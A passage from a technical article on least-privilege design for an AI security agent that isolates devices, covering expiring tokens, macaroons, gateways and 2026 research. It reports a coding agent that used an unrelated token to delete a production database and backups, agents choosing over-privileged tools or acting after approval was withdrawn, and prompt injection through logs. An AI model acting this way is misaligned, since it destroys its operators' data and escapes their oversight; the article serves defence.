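Some unused permissions are still necessary. The agent might go three months without searching a table because no attack required it. Before removing access to a table, the firm can rerun a few dozen old alerts with that access turned off, including some from real attacks, and see whether the agent still reaches the right verdicts.

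Reviews of unused permissions also miss a permission that the agent uses every day but that covers more devices than it needs. Machine.Isolate would pass every review because the agent isolates 12 devices a day, even if it never needs to isolate any of the 150 critical ones. The reviewer should therefore also compare the devices the agent has isolated with those it could isolate. If the agent could isolate the domain controllers, its role isn't narrow yet, even if it contains few permissions.

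## The case for authority issued per task that expires

The invented firm's agent needs permission to isolate devices for about a minute a day, but a permanent role gives it that permission all day. With just-in-time authority, the agent keeps a permanent identity and permanent read access to the logs, but gets permission to isolate devices only when a case requires it. That permission covers one case and ends when the case closes or a time limit passes.

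In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its permissions, by using a temporary role, a short-lived token or an approval for a single action. The agent normally works with a minimal role, gains extra permissions when a workflow needs them, and loses them automatically afterwards. Every service it calls should also check the agent's role and scope on each request. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". The guidance contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm expiring permissions prevent.

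The main advantage for the invented firm is that someone who copies the agent's tokens at a random moment will usually get only read access. The isolation permission is also unlikely to grow over the years, because it ends after each case. Each grant can specify the alert and the device, whereas a permanent role links an isolation to an alert only through a comment that a thief could make up.

### How the agent gets a token for one case

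Suppose the agent decides at 3 a.m. that the laptop in accounts is under attack. It can get permission through token exchange, in which a program trades the tokens it has for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the procedure. (RFCs are the documents that set internet standards.) At the invented firm, it could work like this:

1. The firm's alert service signs a short-lived token that says alert 1234 is open and concerns this laptop.
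2. The agent sends that token to the firm's token issuer as the "subject token", which identifies the party the agent is acting for. It adds its own identity token as the "actor token" and names the service it wants to call.
3. The issuer checks both tokens against the firm's policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the issuer returns a new token and its lifetime in seconds.

The firm chooses the subject. During the day it could be an analyst, but there might be nobody signed in at night, so this example uses the alert service.

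The standard allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the service that receives the token can't tell the agent from the party it acts for, which is the same problem that arose when the agent borrowed Maria's account. The invented firm should choose delegation, because the token can then identify both.

The issuer should also require the agent to prove its identity. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. They also note that the exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. If the alert service cancels its token a minute later, the isolation token still works unless the firm has built a way to cancel it too.

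Token exchange becomes harder when several agents handle a case in turn. A token can list earlier agents, but the standard lacks common rules for checking that list, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. Both proposals are still drafts, so a firm that passes cases between agents will have to write its own rules for now.

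### Naming one device and one action

An ordinary scope is a short label, such as Machine.Isolate, that doesn't specify a device or an alert. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a field called `authorization_details` for much more exact requests. One of its examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. The invented firm could likewise define a permission to isolate a particular laptop.

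The issuer must refuse a request that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. The firm should therefore make the device a required field, so that a request without one fails instead of producing a token that covers every device. The firm should also request one action at a time, because each action in a list applies to everything else in the same request.

The standard doesn't define a format for isolation requests. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that programs also have no standard way to look up the fields an issuer expects. Even if two EDR vendors adopted the standard, an agent might need a different request for each.

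### Tying the token to a key

Even a narrow token is useful to a thief if it works for anyone who presents it. *RFC 9449* describes how to make a token sender-constrained. The agent creates a private and public key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent then sends a short proof, signed with the private key, alongside the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that proof. RFC 8705, an older standard, achieves much the same by tying the token to the certificate the agent uses for its encrypted connection.

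A hijacked agent still passes either check, as does a thief who has the private key or controls the server.

The table shows a token that combines these pieces for the laptop in accounts. Times are in seconds since the start of 1970, as is usual in such tokens.

| Claim | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://tokens.example.com` | Identifies the firm's token issuer |
| `sub` | `alert-service` | Identifies the party the agent acts for |
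| `act` | `triage-agent` | Identifies the agent |
| `aud` | `https://isolation.example.com` | Names the only service that should accept the token |
| `iat` | `1793588400` | Issued at 03:00 UTC on 2 November 2026 |
| `exp` | `1793588700` | Expires at 03:05 UTC |
| `jti` | `7f3a-0012` | Lets the service recognise and refuse a second use |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Makes the token useless without the private key |
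| `authorization_details`: `type` | `endpoint_isolation` | Tells the service how to read the next five fields |
| `locations` | `https://isolation.example.com` | Says where the permission applies |
| `actions` | `isolate` | Excludes releasing the device |
| `identifier` | `laptop-0417` | Names the one device |
| `alert_id` | `1234` | Names the alert |
| `isolation_type` | `Full` | Excludes the type that blocks printers and routers |

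This token permits much less than Machine.Isolate, which also allows releasing devices from isolation and probably covers every device in the firm. But the service that receives the token has to enforce each line of it. If the service checks only the signature and the expiry time, the agent can use a token for laptop-0417 to isolate a domain controller.

### Tokens that the agent can narrow itself

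Once an issuer has signed a token like this one, nobody can change it. To pass on less authority, the agent has to request another token from the issuer. A macaroon is a kind of token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone, but can't widen. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to pass authority between agents.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a piece of text into a code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

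```
code 0 = HMAC(issuer's secret, "request=1234")
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "action=isolate")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "device=laptop-0417")
```

The token contains the three pieces of text and the last code, code 2. Anyone who holds it can add a fourth restriction using code 2 as the key. To remove the device restriction, a thief would need code 1, which the token no longer contains. The issuer has the secret, so it can recalculate the whole chain and detect any change.

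The invented firm's agent could add "expires in 30 seconds" to the macaroon before handing it to the isolation tool. That would protect against theft of the tool's copy, but the agent would still have the original without that limit. The issuer should therefore name the device in the macaroon when issuing it, because a hijacked agent cannot be relied on to narrow its own authority.

CAPMAS also chooses the starting permissions. It compares the wording of a request with descriptions of the available permissions and grants a limited number of the closest matches. In tests with 1,217 to 3,176 permissions, it granted over 99.5% fewer than a system that grants them all, but it missed a needed permission in about 10% of requests. This method could help a general office assistant, but an agent with one dangerous action doesn't need it, and a fixed rule would avoid those misses.

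Macaroons and token exchange both complete a delegation operation in less than a millisecond, so although Veski and colleagues report that macaroons are 30 times faster, the firm wouldn't notice the difference at 12 isolations a day. A complete request in their prototype averaged 10.8 seconds, about ten of which were spent on the language model. CAPMAS also assumes that the agents' code is trustworthy and only the model's reasoning may go wrong, so its basic design doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over an agent's server.

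### How much a short life helps

The time limit protects less than it may seem to. Suppose a thief steals a token that can isolate any device, and Microsoft's limits of 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour apply. A 60-minute token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, and the thief needs only 15 minutes to send 1,500 commands. A five-minute token has two and a half minutes left on average, which is still enough to send 250 commands.

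| Token | Average time left | Isolations possible in that time | Isolations if stolen as soon as issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, any device | 30 minutes | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5 minutes, any device | 2.5 minutes | 250 | 500 |
| 1 minute, any device | 30 seconds | 50 | 100 |
| 5 minutes, one device | 2.5 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The third column's average for the 60-minute token is slightly too high. In a quarter of thefts, the token has fewer than 15 minutes left, so the true average is about 1,310.

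A five-minute token lifetime therefore cuts the damage to roughly a fifth, but 250 isolations could still include all 150 critical devices. Isolating those devices takes 90 seconds, and a five-minute token has at least that much time left in 70% of thefts.

Issuing tokens only when the agent needs them also reduces the time in which one can be stolen. Twelve five-minute tokens cover one hour of the day, so a thief who gets into the server briefly at a random moment has about a one-in-24 chance of finding one. But a thief who can stay may have to wait only an hour or two for the next token, and can then use it for the full five minutes.

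A short-lived token can still cause a great deal of harm if nothing limits the number of actions it permits or the devices they target. Limiting the token to one device reduces the damage far more than shortening its life does, and the firm was probably about to isolate that device anyway.

### Whether EDR products accept such tokens

The token in the table may not work with the firm's EDR. Microsoft's page for the isolation command lists Machine.Isolate as the required permission and describes no way to tie a token to one device or alert. CrowdStrike's Hosts: WRITE scope is even broader. The firm can use the two-laptop test described earlier to check what its EDR enforces.

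A firm could try to get a similar result from Microsoft's existing permissions by having a program give the agent Machine.Isolate when a case starts and remove it five minutes later. But an access token from Entra usually works for 60 to 90 minutes, and removing the permission probably won't change a token the agent already has. The program would also need the power to grant permissions, which is more valuable to an attacker than the power to isolate devices. Microsoft's own tool for temporary roles, Privileged Identity Management, doesn't support this kind of background work.

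The more practical answer is to put another service in front of the EDR. That service accepts the narrow token, checks every line of it, and sends the command with its own broader credential. Veski and colleagues use a proxy in the same way for services that don't accept macaroons. The agent's authority then expires as planned, but the service's authority is permanent, and the firm needs to protect it.

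### When a hijacked agent asks for another token

If the issuer grants every properly formatted request, the agent effectively has standing authority, since it only has to request a token first. An attacker who plants text that persuades the agent to isolate a domain controller can also have it request a token for that controller.

The issuer therefore has to base its decision on facts the agent can't change. It shouldn't count the agent's explanation as evidence, because an attacker may have written it. At the invented firm, the issuer could check in the SIEM that the alert is open and concerns the named device, and check in the inventory that the device isn't critical. It could also refuse a second token for the same alert. An attacker could still get an ordinary laptop isolated by causing a real alert on it, but would have to do so for each laptop.

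*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes making repeated requests progressively harder. (The title does not refer to the company Elastic.) The agent has a small permanent baseline of authority and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires, and every minute the agent holds it uses some of a budget that slowly refills. Powerful permissions use more of the budget, as do requests that closely follow other requests. If the budget runs out, the issuer takes back everything the agent has borrowed. A fixed ceiling also rules out certain combinations of permissions, however much budget is left.

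In one worked example, a coding agent reads planted instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one more private code repository each minute. By the eighth, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5, and the budget can't cover a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget is empty and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling prevents it from publishing the code. This is a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, so it isn't evidence that the method works in practice.

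The budget isn't well suited to isolation because it counts time, and sending an isolation command takes only a moment. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to exposure, not harm. They recommend banning authority whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring separate approval for each use. Analysts can usually reverse an isolation, but they can't undo the harm it caused in the meantime, such as a hospital ward spending hours without patient records.

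The ceiling is more relevant because, in the example, it stops an agent from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to change things outside its own session. An agent that triages alerts and isolates devices combines all three, since attackers write some of the log entries and the logs contain private data. The restriction lasts for the whole session because the agent may still remember what it read after giving up access to the logs. Under this rule, the invented firm would need either an exception for each isolation or a separate agent that receives only a few checked fields. The second option is much like the two-agent design described earlier for a permanent role.

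### How often agents choose more power than they need

Agents may ask for too much authority even when nobody has hijacked them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The elastic least privilege paper cites this finding to support the same point.

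The agents had up to five turns, and the weaker tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error. A run counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. The share of over-privileged runs ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after one weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The 30% figure therefore describes agents under some pressure and shouldn't be read as the rate at which they choose too much power when everything works. The tasks were also simulated and covered fields such as business, databases and healthcare, so they don't show how often a triage agent would do the same.

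If an isolation command fails because a laptop is offline, an agent might ask for broader permissions when it only needs to wait. The issuer should not grant them just because the command failed.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later tested a milder remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have this effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction.

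On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried the others. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best result, agents completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither the labels nor the instruction. Labels take almost no effort to add, so the invented firm may as well use them. But even in the best result, agents failed to complete nearly half the tasks safely, and the paper describes labels as a complement to enforcement.

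### When the case changes but the token still works

A case can change before a five-minute token expires. An analyst might close alert 1234 as a false alarm at 3:02, but the agent's token would still work until 3:05. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about this kind of failure in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved program with different arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

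Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, where the service checks the agent's authority in the same step that carries out the action. The approval must still be valid and cover exactly this action, and the facts it depended on must still be true. Any earlier steps it required must be complete, and the agent's route must still be allowed.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose an analyst approves isolating a server that the inventory lists as a test machine. The server then becomes a domain controller, and a second analyst approves its isolation but withdraws the approval a minute later. A check that tests each condition separately would allow the isolation, because the first approval is valid and the second matches the server's current role. But no valid approval covers isolating a domain controller. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in cases built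 to test for it.

In one experiment, five models worked on service tasks while someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The table shows how many of 36 such runs ended in an unauthorised action for each of the four models with complete results. It leaves out Claude Fable 5 because the model's provider refused some of its runs.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change | Could look up the current status |
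|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Telling the agent about a change clearly helps, but giving it a way to check helps only if the agent uses it. Someone may also withdraw an approval after the agent's last check, so the service has to check too. The services with Santos-Grueiro's protection carried out no unauthorised actions, but this follows from the design, because the services and the scoring applied the same rule.

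When one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action, the approval service issues a reservation that works once, expires, and covers one exact action. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as the action. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. But if someone withdraws the approval, the reservation still works until it expires, so a short lifetime is still useful.

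The invented firm can't add a check to Defender's isolation step, but it can have the service in front of Defender recheck the alert just before sending the command. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate check like this caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the check and the action. For an online laptop, that gap might be a fraction of a second, much shorter than five minutes. If the laptop is off, the command can stay pending for up to three days, so whoever closes an alert should also look for pending isolations.

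The isolation also outlasts the token, which stops working at 3:05. The firm could have a separate program release each device after four hours, but if the attack was real, this would reconnect the attacker. The program would also need a permanent credential with Machine.Isolate. A safer program would only remind an analyst to review each isolation after an hour, so it would not need permission to release devices.

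## The case for a gateway that holds the isolation credential

An EDR that recognises only broad permissions such as Machine.Isolate can't enforce a token's restriction to one laptop, so something in front of it has to. In the fourth arrangement, the gateway does this. The agent can only send the gateway a request that names an alert and a device, and ordinary code without a language model decides whether to send the command to the EDR. An attacker who hijacks the agent or steals its credentials can submit requests to the gateway but can't send commands to the EDR.

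### Treating the model as untrusted

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They consider a system well governed if, even then, it keeps the agent within the authority someone explicitly gave it, makes a stolen credential useless elsewhere, and records who authorised each action. They derive eight requirements from this and call one of them load-bearing: infrastructure outside the model must make every authorisation decision. If the model made those decisions, an attacker who hijacked it could authorise any action.

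Dantuluri and Sundi then examined what four widely used agent technologies provide by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which developers use to build agents, met none of the eight requirements. The authorisation rules of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, met one fully and five partly. The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent, and judged the others from their code or specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so a firm that builds its agent with one has to add the authorisation layer itself.

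Dantuluri and Sundi also built a gateway in about 160 lines of code. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential. The lower figure follows from the design, because the agent's task consisted of 1.5 actions on average. The results show that a small program can reliably enforce a rule, but the firm still has to choose the right rule. An agent whose task is to isolate laptops could still isolate the wrong one. The tests involved no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

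*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), agrees that a prompt can't serve as the point of enforcement. Training a model to resist planted instructions reduces the number of bad requests, but some will still get through. The review defines least privilege at five levels, which the invented firm could apply like this:

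| Level | What to limit | At the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent can see | One tool, which submits an isolation request |
| Call | Whether this step needs the tool | An open alert must justify the request |
| Argument | What the call acts on | The device must appear in the alert and not be critical |
| Data | How much the model gets back | Only "isolated", "refused" or "waiting" |
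| Delegation | What the agent can pass to another agent | Nothing |

Surapani and colleagues also compare places to put the check. Moving it away from the model and closer to the resource makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task. A gateway directly in front of the EDR has information about the alert and the device, but it may not have enough to determine whether planted text prompted the request.

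### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent decides at 3 a.m. to isolate a laptop in the accounts department. It sends the gateway the alert number, 1234, and the device's ID.

1. **Authenticate the agent.** The gateway checks the agent's token and its proof that it holds the matching private key.
2. **Match the device to an open alert.** The gateway looks up alert 1234 in the SIEM with its own read-only credential. It compares the requested ID with the one the EDR recorded, and ignores any explanation from the agent. The alert must be less than 24 hours old, because a hijacked agent with permission to manage alerts could reopen an old one.
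3. **Refuse critical devices.** If the device is on the critical device list, the gateway refuses and calls an analyst, who can isolate it in the EDR's console.
4. **Check the hourly budget.** The gateway counts the isolations it has sent for the agent in the past 60 minutes.
5. **Ask for approval where required.** The firm requires it for servers that aren't on the critical list and for any request over the budget.
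6. **Call the EDR.** The gateway sends the command with its own credential. It always sets the isolation type to "Full", so the agent can't choose the type that blocks printers and routers.
7. **Record the result.** The gateway logs the request before it sends the command, and the EDR's response afterwards.

The third step depends on an accurate list. The gateway should store the list where the agent can't edit it, and identify devices by ID, because names can change. If someone reinstalls a domain controller, it may get a new ID that isn't on the list, so the gateway should also refuse to isolate any device missing from the firm's inventory. The list should include the gateway's own server too, because isolating it might prevent the gateway from sending any more commands.

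For the fifth step, Surapani and colleagues recommend asking for approval only when the answer matters. The approver should see the operation, its target and the sources that influenced it, and have choices such as approving once, narrowing the request or refusing.

The situation may change while the gateway waits for an analyst's answer. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving the agent's current authority a version number that goes up whenever the authority changes. If an analyst approves a request under version 41 and the version is 42 when the gateway is ready to send the command, the gateway refuses and checks everything again. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading. More simply, the gateway can repeat its checks after every approval.

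### The policy in pseudocode

```
rights:
  triage-agent: isolate
  analyst:      approve, release

isolate(caller, alert_id, device_id):
  refuse unless caller has "isolate"
  refuse unless the alert is open, under 24 hours old and lists device_id
  refuse and call an analyst if the device is critical or not in the inventory

  if the device is a server, or the budget has no places left:
      wait up to 15 minutes for an analyst to approve
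      refuse if nobody approves
      repeat the three checks above
  else:
      take one place from the budget    # 5 per rolling hour, 20 per day

  log the request; refuse if the log is unavailable
  send isolate(device_id, type = "Full") to the EDR
  log the EDR's response

release(caller, device_id, reason):
  refuse unless caller has "release"
  log the request; refuse if the log is unavailable
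  send release(device_id) to the EDR
  log the EDR's response
```

Machine.Isolate covers both isolation and release, so the gateway's credential can release any device. But the gateway accepts release requests only from analysts, so an attacker on an isolated laptop can't reconnect it by hijacking the agent.

The gateway has to check the budget and take a place from it in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both take the last place.

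### Five isolations an hour

A limit of five isolations an hour is generous for an agent that isolates 12 devices a day. If those isolations came at random times, more than five would fall in the same clock hour about once every eight years. But five an hour allows 120 a day, ten times what the agent needs, so the policy adds a limit of 20 a day. Random variation would push requests past that daily limit on about four days a year, and an analyst would then have to approve the extra ones.

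The limit should apply to a rolling hour, so that a thief can't use up two hours' allowance in the few minutes before and after a new clock hour starts.

Legitimate isolations tend to come in bursts, because malicious software can spread to many computers at once. Suppose it reaches 40 laptops. With a budget of five isolations an hour and 20 a day, the agent isolates five immediately and is blocked from isolating the other 35. The hourly limit alone would keep the last laptops online for seven hours, and the daily limit would stop the agent at 20. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, so the attacker would have plenty of time to reach other devices.

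When the budget runs out, the gateway has to call an analyst. It should present the 35 laptops as one list, because an analyst who gets 35 separate questions at 3 a.m. would be tempted to approve them all without reading. The list should come from the SIEM and show which detection rule each laptop triggered. If the analyst approves the list after ten minutes, the gateway can send all 35 commands in about 20 seconds at Microsoft's maximum rate, and the outbreak is under control in less than 11 minutes.

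The attack may reach more laptops in the meantime. The analyst could also raise the budget to 40 for the next hour, but only for devices that trigger the same rule. The increase should end automatically, since people will probably forget to reverse it after a long night. If the first analyst doesn't answer within five minutes, the gateway should call a second. If nobody answers, the remaining laptops stay online unless another system, such as Defender's automatic isolation, acts on them. A firm that can't guarantee an answer at night may want a larger budget for ordinary laptops, but has to accept that a hijacked agent could use it too.

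An attacker might also use up the budget on purpose by triggering real alerts on five unimportant laptops before attacking a sixth. Calling an analyst helps here too, because the request to isolate the sixth laptop then goes to a person.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of mechanisms and concluded that each can at most partly limit what an agent accumulates through a series of permitted calls. Their main concern is information, such as what an assistant can infer from someone's calendar, location and email together. Isolations are much easier to limit, because the gateway only has to count devices.

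### AgentCap's signed tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a policy engine decides whether to allow a call and, if so, issues a signed token for it. A separate gateway checks the token and passes the call to the tool. The token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the session, an expiry time and how many times the agent can use it. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

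Before issuing a token, the policy engine checks seven things:

- the system hasn't locked the agent out;
- the permission exists;
- sensitive arguments don't come only from untrusted text;
- the policy allows the agent's stated purpose;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent holds valid tokens for any permissions this one depends on;
- the new permission wouldn't create a forbidden combination with those it already has.

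The agent supplies the stated purpose itself, so the check restricts what a token is for but doesn't prove that the agent's claim is true.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The last column shows the downside of using AgentCap when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
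|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single run, and neither test covers security alerts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies from descriptions of the tasks the agents would perform, while a security team knows much less in advance about the attacks it will face. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect an argument or label a source as untrusted, so a better policy might have stopped them.

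A smaller experiment shows why a call budget isn't enough. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in one scenario. A simpler system that limited only the credential's lifetime and the number of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out, because it couldn't tell legitimate calls from malicious ones. At the invented firm, the alert check and the critical device list have to make that distinction.

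AgentCap's budget also applies only to a single token. A hijacked agent that has used its token can ask for another, so the firm's hourly count must cover all of the agent's requests. If the firm has only one EDR and one gateway, it could skip the tokens and have one program make the decision and send the command. Signed tokens are more useful when several gateways must enforce the same policy or when agents pass work to each other. An agent can pass on a token only for the same action and resource, and with no more time or budget than its own token has left.

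The firm should be careful about copying AgentCap's trust score. With the default settings, an agent's score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56 after one refused request. The banking example requires 0.8 to send money, so an agent would lose that permission after a single refusal and need 79 normal results to regain it. If the firm set the same threshold for isolation, an attacker could stop the agent from isolating endpoints by planting text that made it submit one bad request. A safer response to a refusal is to tell an analyst and keep accepting valid requests.

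### A credential within the agent's reach

A gateway is of little use if the agent can find another credential that allows the same action. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how an agent found one in April 2026 at PocketOS, his company, which makes car rental software. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single API call.

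PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it could delete anything. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. The agent's rules prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the API gateway, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations.

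Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the main facts but differs on the tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab explains that this token covered the whole account and that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a workspace, project or environment, although he admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, those options limit where a token works but not which operations it allows, so even a token for one project might have been able to delete that project's database. Only the option meant for outside apps acting for a user offers what he calls granular permissions.

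The damage was less than Crane first feared. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a later post quoted by Tom's Hardware, and Railway customers can now undo deletions made through the API for 48 hours. Before the recovery, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and rental businesses had no record of bookings for renters who arrived to collect cars.

Nobody had given the agent that token for its task. The invented firm could have the same problem if an engineer once tested isolation with a script and left the secret on the agent's server. The firm should list every application in Entra that has Machine.Isolate, remove the permission from those that don't need it, and search the agent's server for forgotten secrets. If the agent doesn't need the EDR's API for anything else, the firm can also block traffic from the agent's server to that API, so that a stray credential wouldn't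 work from there.

### When attackers go after the gateway

The gateway moves the permanent credential out of the agent's reach but doesn't get rid of it. Someone who steals the credential can bypass the alert check, the critical device list and the budget, and faces only Microsoft's loose rate limits.

An attack on Railway in October 2026 also illustrates this risk. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attackers combined several exploits, moved between systems, obtained encrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000, and decrypted them. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in such variables. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit.

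A hosting platform is a much bigger target than a gateway for one command because it runs many kinds of software and holds secrets for many customers. The invented firm's gateway can be a short program that accepts two IDs from the agent and reads no log text, so an attacker has far fewer ways in. This advantage shrinks if the firm uses the same gateway for every agent and tool. VotalAI's product, for example, connects applications through a single gateway. That is easier to manage, but one break-in could expose email, HR and isolation together. The firm should keep the isolation credential in a separate gateway.

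### When the policy is wrong

A gateway enforces its rules even when they are wrong. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for mistakes, and it found one in an example with only eight permissions. No agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another rule prohibited. AgentCap's banking policy had a similar mistake.

The invented firm's policy also has a gap. If the agent discovers that a second laptop contacted the same suspicious address as the laptop in accounts, but no alert mentions the second laptop, the gateway will refuse to isolate it. Letting the agent create its own alerts would solve this, but a hijacked agent could then create an alert for any device. Sending such requests to an analyst is safer, though slower.

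The firm can find many of these problems before the gateway goes live by running the policy on past cases. At 12 isolations a day, the past 90 days provide about 1,080 cases. An engineer checks whether the gateway would have been right to refuse each one it would have refused. The engineer should also add requests that ought to fail, such as one to isolate a domain controller and one based on a closed alert, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the policy. Past cases can't show how the policy would handle a new kind of attack, so analysts still need to be able to isolate devices in the console.

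### Delay and upkeep

The checks themselves take almost no time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured 2.6 microseconds per decision, and every step in AgentCap took less than a millisecond. These figures exclude the SIEM and inventory lookups, but even two seconds of lookups would matter little in an investigation that lasts minutes.

Outages are a more serious problem. If the gateway fails at 3 a.m., the agent can't isolate anything, whereas an agent with a permanent role could still isolate devices. The firm can run a second copy on another machine, but both copies have to share one count of isolations, or the agent could isolate ten devices an hour, twice the limit. If the SIEM is down, the gateway can't match the device to an alert, so it should reject the request and call an analyst.

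Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the system. Someone has to keep the critical device list up to date, renew the gateway's certificate, and adapt the code when the EDR's API changes. This may be too much for a company with two security staff. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a single organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools should start with reliable identity and enforcement, plus an audit log, and add the rest as it grows. Such a firm could write the same checks into a playbook that holds the credential, as long as the agent can't edit the playbook.

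### How to scope, host and protect it

The gateway needs permission to isolate devices and to read alerts and the inventory, but not to search logs, change alerts or manage users. As with a permanent role, the firm should authenticate the gateway with federation or a certificate whose key is kept in hardware. If the EDR supports it, the firm should also restrict the credential to the gateway's network address, the kind of control that protected Okta in the Drift thefts.

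The gateway should run on its own server, in a separate cloud account from the agent, with different administrators. The agent should be able to reach the address that accepts requests and nothing else on that server. Any change to the code, the budget or the critical device list should need a second person's approval, because an attacker who can remove a domain controller from the list doesn't need to steal the credential. The gateway should send its logs to storage where it can add entries but not delete them.

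The firm can also limit the damage from a stolen gateway credential by having the gateway, instead of the agent, use the dedicated user account described earlier, which can access only the 5,850 ordinary devices. Defender itself would then reject a thief's commands for the 150 critical devices, but the firm would still have to protect that account.

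## What an attacker gains under each arrangement

The four arrangements differ most in how much harm an attacker can do after stealing the agent's credential or hijacking the agent. The harm from hijacking also depends on how often the agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads, which several researchers measured in 2026.

### Why attackers write much of what the agent reads

Security logs include text written by the people whose activity they record. A web request, for example, carries a user-agent string that should identify the browser. The sender can write anything there, and the server may log it even if it refuses the request. The same is true of the username in a failed login. An attacker can fill both fields without any access to the firm's systems. An attacker who already controls a laptop can also choose the file names, scheduled task names and commands that EDR records.

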